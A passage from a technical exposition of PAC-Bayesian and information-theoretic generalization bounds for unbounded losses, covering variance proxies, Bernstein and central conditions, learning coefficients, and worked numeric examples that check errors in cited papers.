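The change of measure, with h equal to −(n − 1)(λL̂(θ) + ψ(θ, λ)), holds with equality for exactly one posterior, and that posterior is the minimiser. It weights each θ by

π(θ)·exp( −(n − 1)·(λL̂(θ) + ψ(θ, λ)) )

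The Gibbs posterior has no ψ term, so it ranks parameter settings by the empirical risk L̂(θ) alone. For a sub-Gaussian loss, ψ is λ²ν²(θ)/2, and the new posterior ranks settings by L̂(θ) + λν²(θ)/2.

Suppose n = 1,000, λ = 0.1 and two settings have equal prior weight. Setting A has empirical risk 0.20 and variance proxy 1, and setting B has empirical risk 0.18 and variance proxy 4. Without the variance penalty, the Gibbs posterior with the same exponent would give B about 7 times the weight of A. The penalty raises the scores to 0.25 for A and 0.38 for B, so the posterior gives A about 440,000 times the weight of B. B fits the sample slightly better, but its empirical risk is a less reliable estimate of its true risk.

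An analyst who wants a single network can take the θ with the highest posterior density, which minimises

L̂(θ) + ψ(θ, λ)/λ − log π(θ)/(λ(n − 1))

The middle term acts as a regulariser, a penalty that training adds to the empirical risk. Casado and colleagues use it to connect the theorem to two common regularisers, the squared norm of the weights and the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

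### Weight norms

For the weight norm, Casado and colleagues assume that the squared length of the gradient of ℓ(θ, z) with respect to θ is at most M for every θ and z. They also assume that a network with all weights at zero has the same loss on every data point. This is true of a classifier that gives every class the same probability when all its weights are zero.

Under these assumptions, moving from zero to θ changes the loss by at most √M·‖θ‖. If c is the loss at zero, the loss at θ lies between c − √M·‖θ‖ and c + √M·‖θ‖ on every data point. Hoeffding's lemma for an interval of length 2√M·‖θ‖ gives

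J_θ(λ) ≤ λ²·4M‖θ‖²/8 = λ²M‖θ‖²/2

so ν²(θ) = M‖θ‖² and the gap is at most √(2M·E_ρ[‖θ‖²]·κ). This is the corollary that Casado and colleagues print, but their own limit on J_θ is 2Mλ²‖θ‖², four times larger, and would put 8M where the corollary has 2M. The corollary is correct because of Hoeffding's lemma.

The derivation also shows that the loss is bounded for each θ, although the bounds grow without limit over the class. The corollary therefore gives no evidence of how the theorem performs when a single network's loss is unbounded. Squared error with unbounded inputs violates the corollary's assumption because the gradient is then unbounded too.

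The norm penalty has weight ψ/λ. Per unit of ‖θ‖², this is Mλ/2 with Hoeffding's constant and 2Mλ with the looser one. Casado and colleagues mistakenly print 2M/λ, which reverses the effect of λ. With a fixed KL divergence, the best λ shrinks roughly like 1/√n, so the printed penalty would grow with more data when it should shrink.

The norm also makes the bound larger for wide posteriors, because each parameter's variance adds to E_ρ[‖θ‖²]. In the earlier bounds, keeping the prior's width added nothing. Take a million parameters with independent standard normal priors, M = 1, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01. If the posterior equals the prior, the KL divergence is zero, but E_ρ[‖θ‖²] is a million and the bound is 6.1. Prior standard deviations of 0.01 would reduce the bound to 0.061, but moving the posterior mean the same distance from zero would then add 10,000 times as much to the KL divergence.

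### Input gradients

Let g(θ) be the mean squared length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x. It is large when small changes in the input change the network's loss sharply. Casado and colleagues assume that J_θ(λ) ≤ Cλ²g(θ)/2 for some constant C, every θ and every positive λ. The theorem then bounds the gap by √(2C·E_ρ[g(θ)]·κ), and the optimal posterior gives less weight to networks with large input gradients.

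They state that the assumption holds when the inputs come from a strictly uniformly log-concave distribution, such as a normal distribution, and cite Chafaï's *Entropies, Convexity, and Functional Inequalities* (2002). An earlier version of their paper gives the argument, which applies Chafaï's inequality with Φ(x) = −log x. But Chafaï's inequalities require convexity conditions on Φ. A standard condition, used in *Moment inequalities for functions of independent random variables*, is that 1/Φ″ is concave. For −log x, 1/Φ″ is x², which is convex.

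The claim fails for the following loss. Let x be standard normal, and let the loss be 30 for x below 4, fall linearly to 0 between x = 4 and x = 5, and be 0 for x above 5.

- The mean loss is almost exactly 30.
- The gradient is non-zero only between 4 and 5, which has probability 0.000031, so g is 900 × 0.000031, or about 0.028.
- The loss is 0 with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. At λ = 1, J is therefore at least 30 + log(2.9 × 10⁻⁷), or about 14.9.

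The assumption requires 14.9 ≤ 0.014·C, so C must be above 1,000. Moving the drop further out raises the required C without limit, so no constant that depends only on the input distribution works for every loss. A particular set of networks may still satisfy the assumption, and Casado and colleagues report measurements on image classifiers that are consistent with it.

A valid inequality of this kind exists for normal inputs. *On the generalization of bayesian deep nets for multi-class classification* (2020) starts from the log-Sobolev inequality for Gaussian distributions, which relates the CGF to gradients. For standard normal inputs it gives

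J_θ(λ) ≤ (λ/2)·∫ g_α(θ) dα, with α running from 0 to λ

where g_α(θ) is the mean squared gradient after reweighting the inputs by exp(−αℓ). The reweighting favours inputs with a small loss, so a rare drop like the one in the example counts much more. If the squared gradient of θ never exceeds G(θ), the right-hand side is at most λ²G(θ)/2. The largest squared gradient is then a valid proxy for each θ, although the average one is not.

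### The scale parameter does not average

For sub-exponential losses, each θ also has its own scale parameter b(θ), and the limit λ²ν²(θ)/2 holds only for λ up to 1/b(θ). To average this limit over the posterior, λ has to be in range for every θ that ρ uses, except for a set of zero probability. The ceiling on λ is therefore 1/b_max, where b_max is the largest scale parameter in the posterior's support. If the best λ is above the ceiling, the bound is

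b_max·κ + E_ρ[ν²(θ)]/(2b_max)

In linear regression, settings with s² = 1 have variance proxy 4 and b = 4, while settings with s² = 10 have variance proxy 400 and b = 40. Suppose the posterior gives only 0.001 of its mass to the settings with s² = 10. The average proxy is then 4.4, and at κ = 0.1 the bound would be 0.94 if λ were unrestricted. But λ can't exceed 1/40, so the bound is 4.05. Reducing the mass on those settings to one in a million would barely change the bound, because their b would still limit λ to 1/40.

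With a normal posterior over unrestricted weights, b_max is infinite, so no positive λ is allowed. *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control* (Herceg, 2026) describes the same problem for squared costs in control engineering. *Finite sample behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the Poisson model* describes a related trade-off for CGFs that are well behaved only near zero. The posterior must be narrow enough to control the CGF term but wide enough to keep the KL divergence from growing too large.

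Non-negative losses avoid the ceiling on λ because J_θ(λ) is at most λL(θ) for every λ. The sub-exponential bound on J_θ(λ) can be used for settings where λ is in range, and λL(θ) for the others. In the example, the bad settings have a risk of 10 and a posterior share of 0.001, so they add at most 0.01 to the generalisation bound, which totals 0.90 instead of 4.05.

### Does the loss have to be sub-exponential?

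A February 2024 version of the paper by Casado and colleagues includes an example with infinitely many parameter settings θ₁, θ₂, …, where the loss of θᵢ has a gamma distribution with scale 1/i. The CGF of θᵢ is supposedly finite only for λ below 1/i, so a posterior that gives positive weight to every setting would leave no usable λ.

The example has two errors. If X has a gamma distribution with scale c, the mean of exp(λX) is finite for λ below 1/c. With a scale of 1/i, the range of allowed λ therefore extends up to i, so it grows with i. The stated range requires a rate (the inverse of the scale) of 1/i.

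The other error is more important, because correcting the scale doesn't fix it. The paper defines the CGF with L(θ) − ℓ in the exponent and λ ≥ 0, so the loss enters as exp(−λℓ). For a gamma loss with shape k and scale c,

J(λ) = λkc − k·log(1 + cλ)

which is finite for every positive λ. It is also at most λ²kc²/2, and kc² is the variance of the loss, so the variance itself is a valid one-sided proxy. The gamma example does not limit λ at all.

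The same version says the theorem applies only if the loss is sub-exponential. This is wrong under its own sign convention, because its losses are non-negative. The final version corrects the remark and notes that a finite average risk E_ρ[L(θ)] is enough to make E_ρ[J_θ(λ)] finite for every λ. It adds that two-sided bounds by this method still require a sub-exponential loss.

As with a single model, though, a useful bound also needs a limit on J_θ(λ) that shrinks faster than λ near zero.

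### Making the bound computable

The average E_ρ[ν²(θ)] depends on the unknown data distribution, so computing the bound requires an upper limit on ν²(θ) that holds simultaneously for every θ the posterior might use. If that limit comes from data, the probability that it fails adds to δ.

The sample variance can replace the variance proxy when losses lie between 0 and a known ceiling τ. *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression* (2026) gives such a bound, whose main term is √(2V̂(KL(ρ, π) + log(1/δ))/n), where V̂ is the sample variance of the loss averaged over the posterior. Another term, proportional to τ/n, covers what the sample variance may have missed. That term includes an unspecified constant, so the bound can't be computed as stated. If the loss has no ceiling, the landslide problem rules out any such correction.

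Herceg computes a bound for an unbounded loss by assuming that the noise is normal with mean zero. A controller steers a linear system subject to this noise, and the loss is a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control efforts. Because the noise is normal, the weighted trajectory is normal too, with a covariance matrix Σ(θ) that depends on the controller. Herceg shows that J_θ(λ) is at most λ² times the sum of the squared entries of Σ(θ), for every positive λ. The variance proxy is therefore twice that sum, which equals the variance of the loss.

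Only the covariance of the disturbances is unknown. Herceg estimates it from the sample and adds a margin large enough to cover the estimation error with high probability. Every controller's variance proxy depends on this matrix, so the same margin works for all of them.

Herceg tested the method on a simulated object with a position and a velocity, using a controller with 110 free parameters. Averaged over 20 runs, the results were:

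| Sampled trajectories | Cost on new trajectories | Computed bound | Bound with the true covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.22 | 97.51 | 10.52 |
| 40 | 3.24 | 22.57 | 6.73 |
| 400 | 3.18 | 5.68 | 4.36 |

With 10 trajectories, most of the slack in the bound comes from not knowing the covariance, but the bound was still useful as a training objective. Controllers that minimised it had a loss of 3.22 on new trajectories, compared with 4.96 for an ordinary penalty on squared parameters and 164 for no penalty. With 400 trajectories, both penalised methods reached 3.18 and the unpenalised one reached 3.19.

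The computed bound assumes that the disturbances are normal and that their scale is known. Herceg used that scale to set the margin. A rare, enormous gust could make the bound far too low, as the landslide does for the train network.

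## What is gained when the variance proxy shrinks with the excess risk?

For large n, every margin so far shrinks like 1/√n. This is unavoidable for the risk of a single model, because the average of n losses with variance V fluctuates by about √(V/n). But an analyst may only want to know how much worse a trained model is than the best available one. Let θ* be a setting with the smallest population risk. The excess risk is Δ(θ) = L(θ) − L(θ*), and its sample version is Δ̂(θ) = L̂(θ) − L̂(θ*). Both empirical risks use the same data points, so much of the noise cancels when we subtract them.

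Suppose the best train-forecasting network has normal errors ε with variance 1, and another network always forecasts 0.1 minutes more. Under squared error, the second network's excess risk is 0.01. On 10,000 journeys, each network's empirical risk has a standard error of about 0.014, which is larger than the excess risk. But the networks' losses on each journey differ by only 0.01 − 0.2ε, because the ε² terms cancel. This difference has a standard deviation of 0.2, so its average over the sample has a standard error of 0.002, and the better network almost always has the lower empirical risk.

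### From 1/√n to 1/n

In this example the variance of the loss difference is 0.04, four times the excess risk. If the second network were off by only 0.01 minutes, both would be a hundred times smaller. So models close to the best one are the easiest to compare with it.

A model with excess risk x can look as good as the best model on n samples only if chance fluctuations are at least as large as x. If the difference between their losses has constant variance V, this can happen for x up to about √(V/n). If the variance is instead Cx for some constant C, this requires √(Cx/n) ≥ x, so x is at most C/n. With V = C = 4 and n = 10,000, the two limits are 0.02 and 0.0004.

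The PAC-Bayes bound changes in the same way. It limits the gap by K/(λn) + λν²/2, where K is the KL divergence plus log(1/δ). With a fixed ν², the second term vanishes only if λ shrinks as n grows, which produces the 1/√n rate. When the bound is applied to loss differences with variance proxy CΔ(θ), the second term becomes λC/2 times the average excess risk and can be moved to the left-hand side. If λ = 1/C is in the allowed range, this choice bounds half the average excess risk by the average of Δ̂ plus CK/n. This λ does not depend on n, so the bound has no 1/√n term.

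*Bayes meets Bernstein at the Meta Level* (2023) gives the standard condition of this kind, Bernstein's condition, for bounded losses:

E[(ℓ(θ, z) − ℓ(θ*, z))²] ≤ c·Δ(θ) for every θ

A weaker version has Δ(θ)^(1/κ) on the right-hand side, with κ ≥ 1. The rate is then n^(−κ/(2κ−1)), which is 1/n for κ = 1, n^(−2/3) for κ = 2, and approaches 1/√n as κ grows. Alquier notes that these rates are optimal in the worst case.

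The faster rate applies to the excess risk, not to a high-probability bound on the generalisation gap. Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021) explain in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* that excess-risk bounds can drop the 1/√n term because they subtract the loss of the best model. An excess-risk bound limits how much worse a model is than the best model in its class, which may itself be poor.

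### The central condition

The expected gap can also shrink like 1/n. Wu, Manton and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors*, show this for the simple problem of estimating the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 by the sample mean, under squared error. The true expected gap is 2/n. They bound it using the mutual information between the estimate and a single data point, which is finite here even though the algorithm is deterministic.

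With n = 100, the gap is 0.02. If the CGF condition is on the loss, the bound is about 0.14 and shrinks like 1/√n. If it is on the loss difference, the same formula gives about 0.028 and shrinks like 1/n, because the proxy is then 8/n. Wu and colleagues describe the loss difference as sub-Gaussian. This isn't strictly true, because for any fixed n its MGF is infinite once λ is large enough. The bound still holds because it uses only one value of λ, about 0.35, where their inequality is true. With the exact CGF at λ = ½, the bound is 0.02005.

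To avoid a proxy that changes with n, they introduce the (η, c)-central condition. For some η > 0 and some c between 0 and 1,

log E[exp(−η(ℓ(θ, z) − ℓ(θ*, z)))] ≤ −cη·E[Δ(θ)]

Here E averages over both a new data point and the trained parameters. For a single fixed θ, a CGF condition with proxy CΔ(θ) implies the central condition with η = λ and c = 1 − λC/2. If the trained parameters vary from sample to sample, c has to be smaller. When the excess risk never exceeds M, c = (1 − exp(−aM))/(λM) works, with a = λ(1 − λC/2). The central condition is weaker than the CGF condition because it involves only one λ and one tail, and because a few bad parameter settings matter little if training rarely picks them. Wu and colleagues remark that a sub-Gaussian condition can match the central condition only if the variance proxy scales with the excess risk.

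The corollary for sub-exponential differences has a misprint that hides the need for the variance proxy to shrink with the excess risk. It allows η up to ν²/E[Δ], but the proof requires η ≤ E[Δ]/ν². For an excess risk E[Δ] of 0.01 and a proxy ν² of 0.04, the printed limit is 4 and the correct one is 0.25. Under the correct limit, if the proxy stays constant while the excess risk shrinks, η must go to zero and the fast rate is lost.

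Wu and colleagues also tested the condition on logistic regression with two inputs, training 500 times at each sample size from 50 to 500. With η = 0.8 they estimated c ≈ 0.385, and the estimate did not depend on the sample size.

The condition can fail even in a simple problem. Let z be standard normal, and let a model predict either 1 or −1 under squared error. Both predictions are optimal, so the excess risk is zero, but their losses differ by 4z, which has variance 16, so no finite C can keep the variance below C times the excess risk. If we choose the prediction that fits the sample better, the expected generalisation gap is √(8/(πn)), or 0.16 at n = 100. If z has mean 1 instead, the condition holds and the expected gap at n = 100 is below 10⁻²². It also holds with a mean of 0.01, but the excess risk of predicting −1 is then only 0.04, so C must be at least 400.

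In general, a proxy of CΔ(θ) requires all optimal settings to have the same loss on every data point. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, make the same observation about log-loss, where the condition is called "relatively finite variance" and forces all optimal parameters to give the same distribution. The condition therefore allows several optimal weight settings only if they all compute the same function.

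### Two inequalities for the Gibbs posterior

Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, build a high-probability bound on the two-sided version of the condition. They assume that, for every θ and every λ with |λ| ≤ 1/b,

log E[exp(λ(ℓ(θ, z) − ℓ(θ*, z) − Δ(θ)))] ≤ λ²CΔ(θ)/2

(The range is written as 1/(2b).) The loss difference is therefore sub-exponential, with the same scale parameter for all settings and a variance proxy that falls to zero at the optimum.

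Their bound covers the Gibbs posterior with weights π(θ)·exp(−ωnL̂(θ)). The learning rate ω controls how strongly the data outweigh the prior, and it must be below both 2/C and 1/b. The proof goes like this:

1. Set λ = −ω in the condition and apply the change of measure. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the Gibbs posterior's average excess risk, times (1 − ωC/2), is at most E_ρ[Δ̂] + (KL(ρ, π) + log(2/δ))/(ωn), where ρ is the Gibbs posterior itself.
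2. The Gibbs posterior minimises that expression over all ρ. The inequality therefore still holds with any other distribution ρ on the right-hand side.
3. Set λ = ω. For a ρ that does not depend on the sample, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, E_ρ[Δ̂] is at most (1 + ωC/2)·E_ρ[Δ] + (KL(ρ, π) + log(2/δ))/(ωn).
4. Combine the two inequalities. The right-hand side no longer contains the sample.
5. Choose the ρ that minimises it, which weights θ by π(θ)·exp(−tnΔ(θ)) with t = (1 + ωC/2)ω/2.

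The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average excess risk under the Gibbs posterior is at most

2/((1 − ωC/2)ωn) · [ −log E_π[exp(−tnΔ(θ))] + log(2/δ) ]

Step 3 uses the upper tail of the loss difference. Alquier's earlier theorem for bounded losses can skip this step because it bounds only the average over samples, and the mean of Δ̂(θ) is exactly Δ(θ).

### The learning coefficient

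The factor exp(−tnΔ(θ)) is close to 1 where the excess risk Δ(θ) is well below 1/n and close to 0 where it is well above. The remaining expectation is therefore roughly the prior probability that Δ(θ) is at most 1/n.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes how this probability behaves for a small threshold ε. If Δ is an analytic function of the parameters and the prior is smooth and positive, the probability that Δ(θ) ≤ ε is approximately a constant times

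ε^r · (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent r is the learning coefficient, also called the real log canonical threshold, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A smaller r means that near-optimal parameters are more plentiful. Three excess-risk functions show the range, each with a uniform prior on [−1, 1] for every parameter:

| Excess risk | Probability that Δ ≤ ε | r | m | Value at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
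| w² | √ε | ½ | 1 | 0.01 |
| a² + b² | πε/4 | 1 | 1 | 0.00008 |
| a²b² | √ε·(1 + ½ log(1/ε)) | ½ | 2 | 0.056 |

The last function arises from a two-layer network with one weight in each layer, a and b. The network predicts abx, where x is ±1 and the correct output is always zero. The error is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the near-optimal settings form a cross around the two axes. At this ε, the cross has about 700 times the prior probability of the small disc that a² + b² gives.

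For harder functions, mathematicians look for coordinates in which Δ is a product of even powers u₁^(2k₁)·u₂^(2k₂)…, times a factor that stays away from zero. The change of coordinates contributes a volume factor u₁^(h₁)·u₂^(h₂)…. Each coordinate with k above zero gives a candidate (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest candidate is r, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. Wang and Yang work through the example (x² + y²)z². Substituting y = xv turns it into x²z²(1 + v²) with volume factor |x|. The candidates are then 1 from x and ½ from z, so r = ½ and m = 1.

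Setting ε to 1/n and taking minus the logarithm turns the bound into the form that Wang and Yang highlight:

2/((1 − ωC/2)ωn) · [ r log n − (m − 1) log log n + log(2/δ) + constant ]

With d parameters, r is at most d/2, and it equals d/2 when there is a single optimum with curvature in every direction.

### Squared error with bounded outputs

Wang and Yang verify their assumption for regression. The label is f*(x) + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian with proxy σ². The function f* and all candidate functions f lie between −B₀ and B₀. If g = f(x) − f*(x), then |g| ≤ 2B₀, the excess risk is Δ = E[g²], and the loss difference is g² − 2εg.

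1. Average over the noise for fixed x. The term −2εg contributes a factor of at most exp(2σ²λ²g²).
2. What remains is exp(2σ²λ²Δ) times the mean of exp(τ(g² − Δ)), with τ = λ + 2σ²λ².
3. The variable g² lies between 0 and 4B₀², and its variance is at most E[g⁴] ≤ 4B₀²Δ. Bernstein's inequality limits the logarithm of that mean to 4B₀²Δτ²/(2(1 − 4B₀²|τ|/3)).
4. If |λ| is at most 3/(16B₀²) and at most 1/(2σ²), then |τ| ≤ 2|λ| and the bracket in the denominator is at least ½. The limit is then 16B₀²λ²Δ.

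The total is (16B₀² + 2σ²)λ²Δ, which equals λ²CΔ/2 for C = 32B₀² + 4σ², so the lemma is correct. Sub-Gaussian noise is enough because the noise enters the difference in losses only linearly. The loss itself contains the squared noise, which is only sub-exponential.

For B₀ = σ = 1, C is 36 and the learning rate must be below 1/18. The prefactor is smallest at ω = 1/C = 1/36, where it equals 4C/n = 144/n. With r = 50, m = 1, δ = 0.01 and the constant left out, the bound for 10,000 data points is 0.0144 × (460.5 + 5.3), or 6.7. This is useless, because the excess risk can't exceed 4 when all outputs lie between −1 and 1. With a million points, the bound is 0.10.

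The missing constant can change these figures a lot. Suppose a model stores one number between −1 and 1 for each of 100 equally common train routes, the correct numbers are all zero, and the prior is uniform. Then Δ is the average of the squares of the 100 stored numbers, and r is 50. Computing the expectation without the approximation gives 0.84 at n = 10,000 and 0.041 at n = 1,000,000. At large n the constant is about −412, so it cancels most of r log n.

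For normal noise with variance 1, the actual average excess risk in this example is about 1,900/n, or 0.0019 at a million points. Most of this comes from the low learning rate, which makes the posterior wide. The ordinary Bayesian posterior corresponds to ω = ½, nine times the largest value the theorem allows.

Asymptotic theory gives a much smaller figure. Levine quotes Sumio Watanabe's result that the average KL divergence between the truth and the Bayesian prediction approaches r/n. With noise of variance 1, this corresponds to an excess squared error of 2r/n, or 0.0001 for r = 50 and a million points. But Watanabe's formula describes the average error in the limit of large n, while Wang and Yang's bound holds for each n with a stated probability.

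Two changes to the proof reduce the constant 144 in the prefactor. In step 3 of the general argument, ρ does not depend on the sample, so Jensen's inequality gives the same result without the KL term. This halves the prefactor and replaces log(2/δ) with 2·log(2/δ). Step 1 needs only the lower tail of the loss difference. For that tail, Maurer's argument for non-negative variables, applied to g², gives C = 4B₀² + 4σ², which is 8 instead of 36, and allows ω = 1/8. With both changes, the prefactor is 16/n. In the route example with a million points, the bound falls from 0.041 to 0.0070.

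### ReLU networks

In a ReLU network, each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias, or zero if that total is negative. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, study data generated by a ReLU network smaller than the trained one, with normally distributed noise added. They show that if the inputs are bounded or non-negative, r is at most half the number of parameters in the smaller network, however large the trained network is.

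Suppose the true function is a network with 9 inputs, hidden layers of 5 and 7 units, and one output. It has 50 + 42 + 8 = 100 parameters, so r is at most 50. If the trained network has two hidden layers of 1,000 units, it has about 1.01 million parameters, so the general limit of d/2 is about 506,000.

The spare units explain the difference. If a spare unit's bias and incoming weights are all negative and its inputs are non-negative, it outputs zero. Its outgoing weights can then take any value, and small changes to its incoming weights have no effect. These parameters can vary within a region of fixed size, so they don't contribute to the exponent r.

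With unbounded inputs of both signs, a unit in the first hidden layer can't be switched off this way. For such inputs, Nagayasu and Watanabe add half the product of the number of spare first-layer units and the number of units in the true network's next layer. In the example this is 995 × 7/2, or about 3,480, so r may depend on the width after all.

Wang and Yang combine the smaller limit with their theorem and their squared-error lemma to bound the excess risk of ReLU regression. They don't mention the condition on the inputs, but they require bounded outputs and say that restricting the weights to a compact set ensures this. For ReLU networks, that restriction bounds the outputs only if the inputs are bounded too, and bounded inputs also remove the extra term.

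### What the theorem leaves out

**Network size.** Wang and Yang describe the constant in their ReLU bound as independent of n, but it can still depend on the size of the network. In the example, switching off a spare unit requires 10 negative parameters in the first hidden layer and 6 in the second (the five weights from active units and the bias). If the prior makes each parameter independently positive or negative with equal probability, the region in which all spare units are off has probability 2^(−15,908). The negative logarithm of this probability is about 11,000, compared with r log n ≈ 690 at a million points. A constant obtained this way raises the bound from 0.10 to about 1.7. A sharper calculation might find more near-optimal parameters, but a small r does not by itself make the bound small.

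The same problem appears in the theorem on matrix completion, the task of recovering a matrix from a noisy sample of its entries. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 2, modelled as a product of two factors with inner dimension 10, r is 5,982 and half the parameter count is 10,000. With a million observations, r log n is about 83,000. The theorem gives the constant's order as H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm, where H is the inner dimension and d₁ and d₂ are the sides of the matrix. If C is 36, this comes to about 3.6 million, before multiplying by an unspecified numerical factor.

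Both the squared-error lemma and the ReLU limit on r assume realisability, meaning that some setting of the network gives exactly the true function. The example with predictions of 1 and −1 violates this assumption, since the correct prediction is 0, and the condition fails for every C. An analyst also can't compute r directly from the data, because it depends on the unknown true function.

For classification with logistic loss, Wang and Yang assume bounded logits (the network's raw outputs, before conversion to probabilities) and true class probabilities between τ and 1 − τ. They prove the condition with C = 8/(τ(1 − τ)), but only for functions close to f*, whereas the theorem assumes it for every θ. They argue that restricting an integral to a smaller region can only increase its negative logarithm. This justifies the restriction in the final expectation, but not in step 1, where the Gibbs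 posterior may put weight on functions far from f*.

This gap can be closed if all logits, including those of f*, lie between −B and B. The expected loss then has a curvature of at least e^B/(1 + e^B)² over the whole range, and Bernstein's inequality gives the condition for every θ with C = 4(1 + e^B)²/e^B. However, C grows exponentially with B. It is about 600 for B = 5 and about 88,000 for B = 10, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.99995. At B = 10, the prefactor 4C/n is 0.35 even with a million data points.

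The theorem concerns an average over the Gibbs posterior, while engineers usually train a network by stochastic gradient descent and keep a single setting of the weights. Levine notes that the theory of the learning coefficient is exact for Bayesian learning but not for gradient descent, and lists the connection between the two as an open problem. Adding Gaussian noise to each gradient step approximately samples from such a posterior, but one would also have to show that the sampler had run long enough to reach the posterior before applying the bound.

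## For which losses and data can the condition be proved?

Much work on neural networks uses bounded losses, which are sub-Gaussian for any data and parameters. For example, Nadjahi, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks*, assume that the loss is sub-Gaussian for every weight setting, as the 0–1 loss is. Proving the condition for an unbounded loss requires facts about the data and the model.

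### Linear regression

In the linear regression example, the constants for a fixed weight vector w depend on its error variance, s² = σₓ²‖w − w*‖² + σ². Germain and colleagues look for a single pair of constants for a whole prior, under which each of the d weights is normal with mean zero and variance σ_π². Their derivation is short:

1. The loss is never negative, so deleting it from exp(λ(L(w) − ℓ)) can only make the expression larger.
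2. What remains is the prior average of exp(λL(w)). Here L(w) is s², which depends on the squared length of a normal vector, so the average has an exact formula. It is finite for λ below 1/(2σₓ²σ_π²).
3. Simplifying the formula and setting λ = 1 gives the sub-gamma constants

ν² = 2[σₓ²(σ_π²d + ‖w*‖²) + σ²(1 − b)] and b = 2σₓ²σ_π²

The scale parameter b doesn't depend on the number of inputs d, but the variance factor ν² grows linearly with d. In the experiment, σₓ² = 1, σ_π² = 0.01, ‖w*‖² = 0.25 and σ² = 1/9. With 20 inputs, b is 0.02 and ν² is 1.12. With 10,000 inputs and the same prior, b is still 0.02 but ν² is 201, and the bound exceeds the empirical risk by at least 102. Shrinking σ_π² in proportion to 1/d would stop this growth.

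This variance factor does not apply to λ below 1. For λ near zero, it would have to be at least the variance of the loss, which averages about 20,000 over the prior in this example and grows like d².

Shalaeva, Fakhrizadeh Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression*, keep the loss in step 1. The n squared errors of a fixed w add up to s² times a chi-squared variable, so the prior average for the whole sample is exactly

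E_π[ exp(nλs²) / (1 + 2λs²)^(n/2) ]

The resulting bound can't converge to the true risk with a normal prior, although Germain and colleagues describe it as converging if λ is well chosen. The average is infinite once λn exceeds 1/b, so the term K/(λn), where K is the KL divergence plus log(1/δ), is at least bK for any sample size. For the posterior they compute, K is about 91 at a million data points, so this term alone adds 1.8 to the bound, while the smallest possible risk is 0.11. Restricting the prior to a ball avoids the problem because s² is then bounded.

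### Networks that are Lipschitz in their inputs

A function f is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most Lr. Every L-Lipschitz function of independent standard normal variables is sub-Gaussian with ν² = L². This is the same log-Sobolev bound on the CGF as before, with L² as the largest squared gradient, and it holds for both positive and negative λ. The proof uses M(λ), the mean of exp(λf).

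1. The log-Sobolev inequality says that λM′(λ) − M(λ) log M(λ) is at most λ²/2 times the mean of ‖∇f‖² exp(λf). Since ‖∇f‖ ≤ L, this is at most λ²L²M(λ)/2.
2. Divide by λ²M(λ). The left-hand side becomes the derivative of log M(λ)/λ, which is therefore at most L²/2.
3. At λ = 0 the ratio log M(λ)/λ equals the mean of f. Integrating from there gives log M(λ) − λE[f] ≤ λ²L²/2.

The variance proxy L² does not depend on the number of inputs. For the linear function w·x, the variance and L² both equal ‖w‖², so no smaller proxy works in general. If the inputs have variance σₓ² instead of 1, the proxy is L²σₓ².

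For a two-class problem, let f(x) be the logit and log(1 + exp(−yf(x))) the loss, with y = ±1. The slope of this loss in the logit is at most 1 in absolute value, so for a fixed label the loss is L-Lipschitz in x. (With several classes the factor is √2 instead of 1.) But the label usually depends on x, and the loss jumps where the label changes. One solution is to assume that the inputs are normal within each class, with a separate mean for each. The loss is then sub-Gaussian with ν² = L² + D²/4, where D is the difference between the two classes' average losses.

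Squared error is not Lipschitz, because its slope grows with the error. Suppose the correct value is g(x) plus normal noise of variance σ², and g is L₀-Lipschitz. The error r = f(x) − y is a Lipschitz function of the inputs and the noise together, so it is sub-Gaussian with proxy τ² = (L + L₀)² + σ². If its mean is zero, its square is sub-exponential:

1. The sub-Gaussian tail gives E[r²ᵐ] ≤ 2·m!·(2τ²)ᵐ.
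2. Subtracting the mean from r² doesn't increase its second or higher moments, since r² is non-negative.
3. Put u = 2τ²|λ| and add up the power series. The centred MGF is at most 1 + 2u²/(1 − u), which for u ≤ ½ is below exp(16τ⁴λ²).

So the condition holds with ν² = 32τ⁴ and b = 4τ². The scale parameter b is the same as for normal errors, and the variance proxy ν² is eight times as large. If the error has mean μ, the same argument gives ν² = 64τ⁴ + 8μ²τ² and b = 8τ².

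Real inputs are not independent normal variables. In *A Convex Relaxation Approach to Generalization Analysis for Parallel Positively Homogeneous Networks*, Tadipatri, Agterberg and colleagues (2025) instead assume the theorem's conclusion, that for every 1-Lipschitz function h of the N inputs, the probability that h(x) differs from its mean by t or more is at most c·exp(−Nt²/(2σ_X²)). Bounded inputs don't guarantee this assumption, which they call mild. Suppose images have 10,000 pixels, and half of the images are entirely black (every pixel is −0.01) and half are entirely white (every pixel is 0.01). The sum of the pixels divided by 100 is a 1-Lipschitz function with mean 0, and it is always −1 or 1. It therefore always differs from its mean by 1, but with σ_X = 1 the assumption allows this with probability at most c·e^(−5,000).

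They also assume that the trained network's Lipschitz constant stays below a fixed limit, and report simulations in which this constant did not grow with the network's width. For two-layer ReLU networks with normal inputs, their bound requires roughly as many examples as parameters, up to logarithmic factors. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs would need about 79,400 examples.

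### Products of spectral norms

To use these results, an analyst needs an upper bound on L. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is at most the product of its layers' spectral norms, whatever its biases.

For three layers of norm 5, the product is 125 and the proxy is 15,625. With 10,000 fresh examples and δ = 0.01, the margin for the two-class log-loss is

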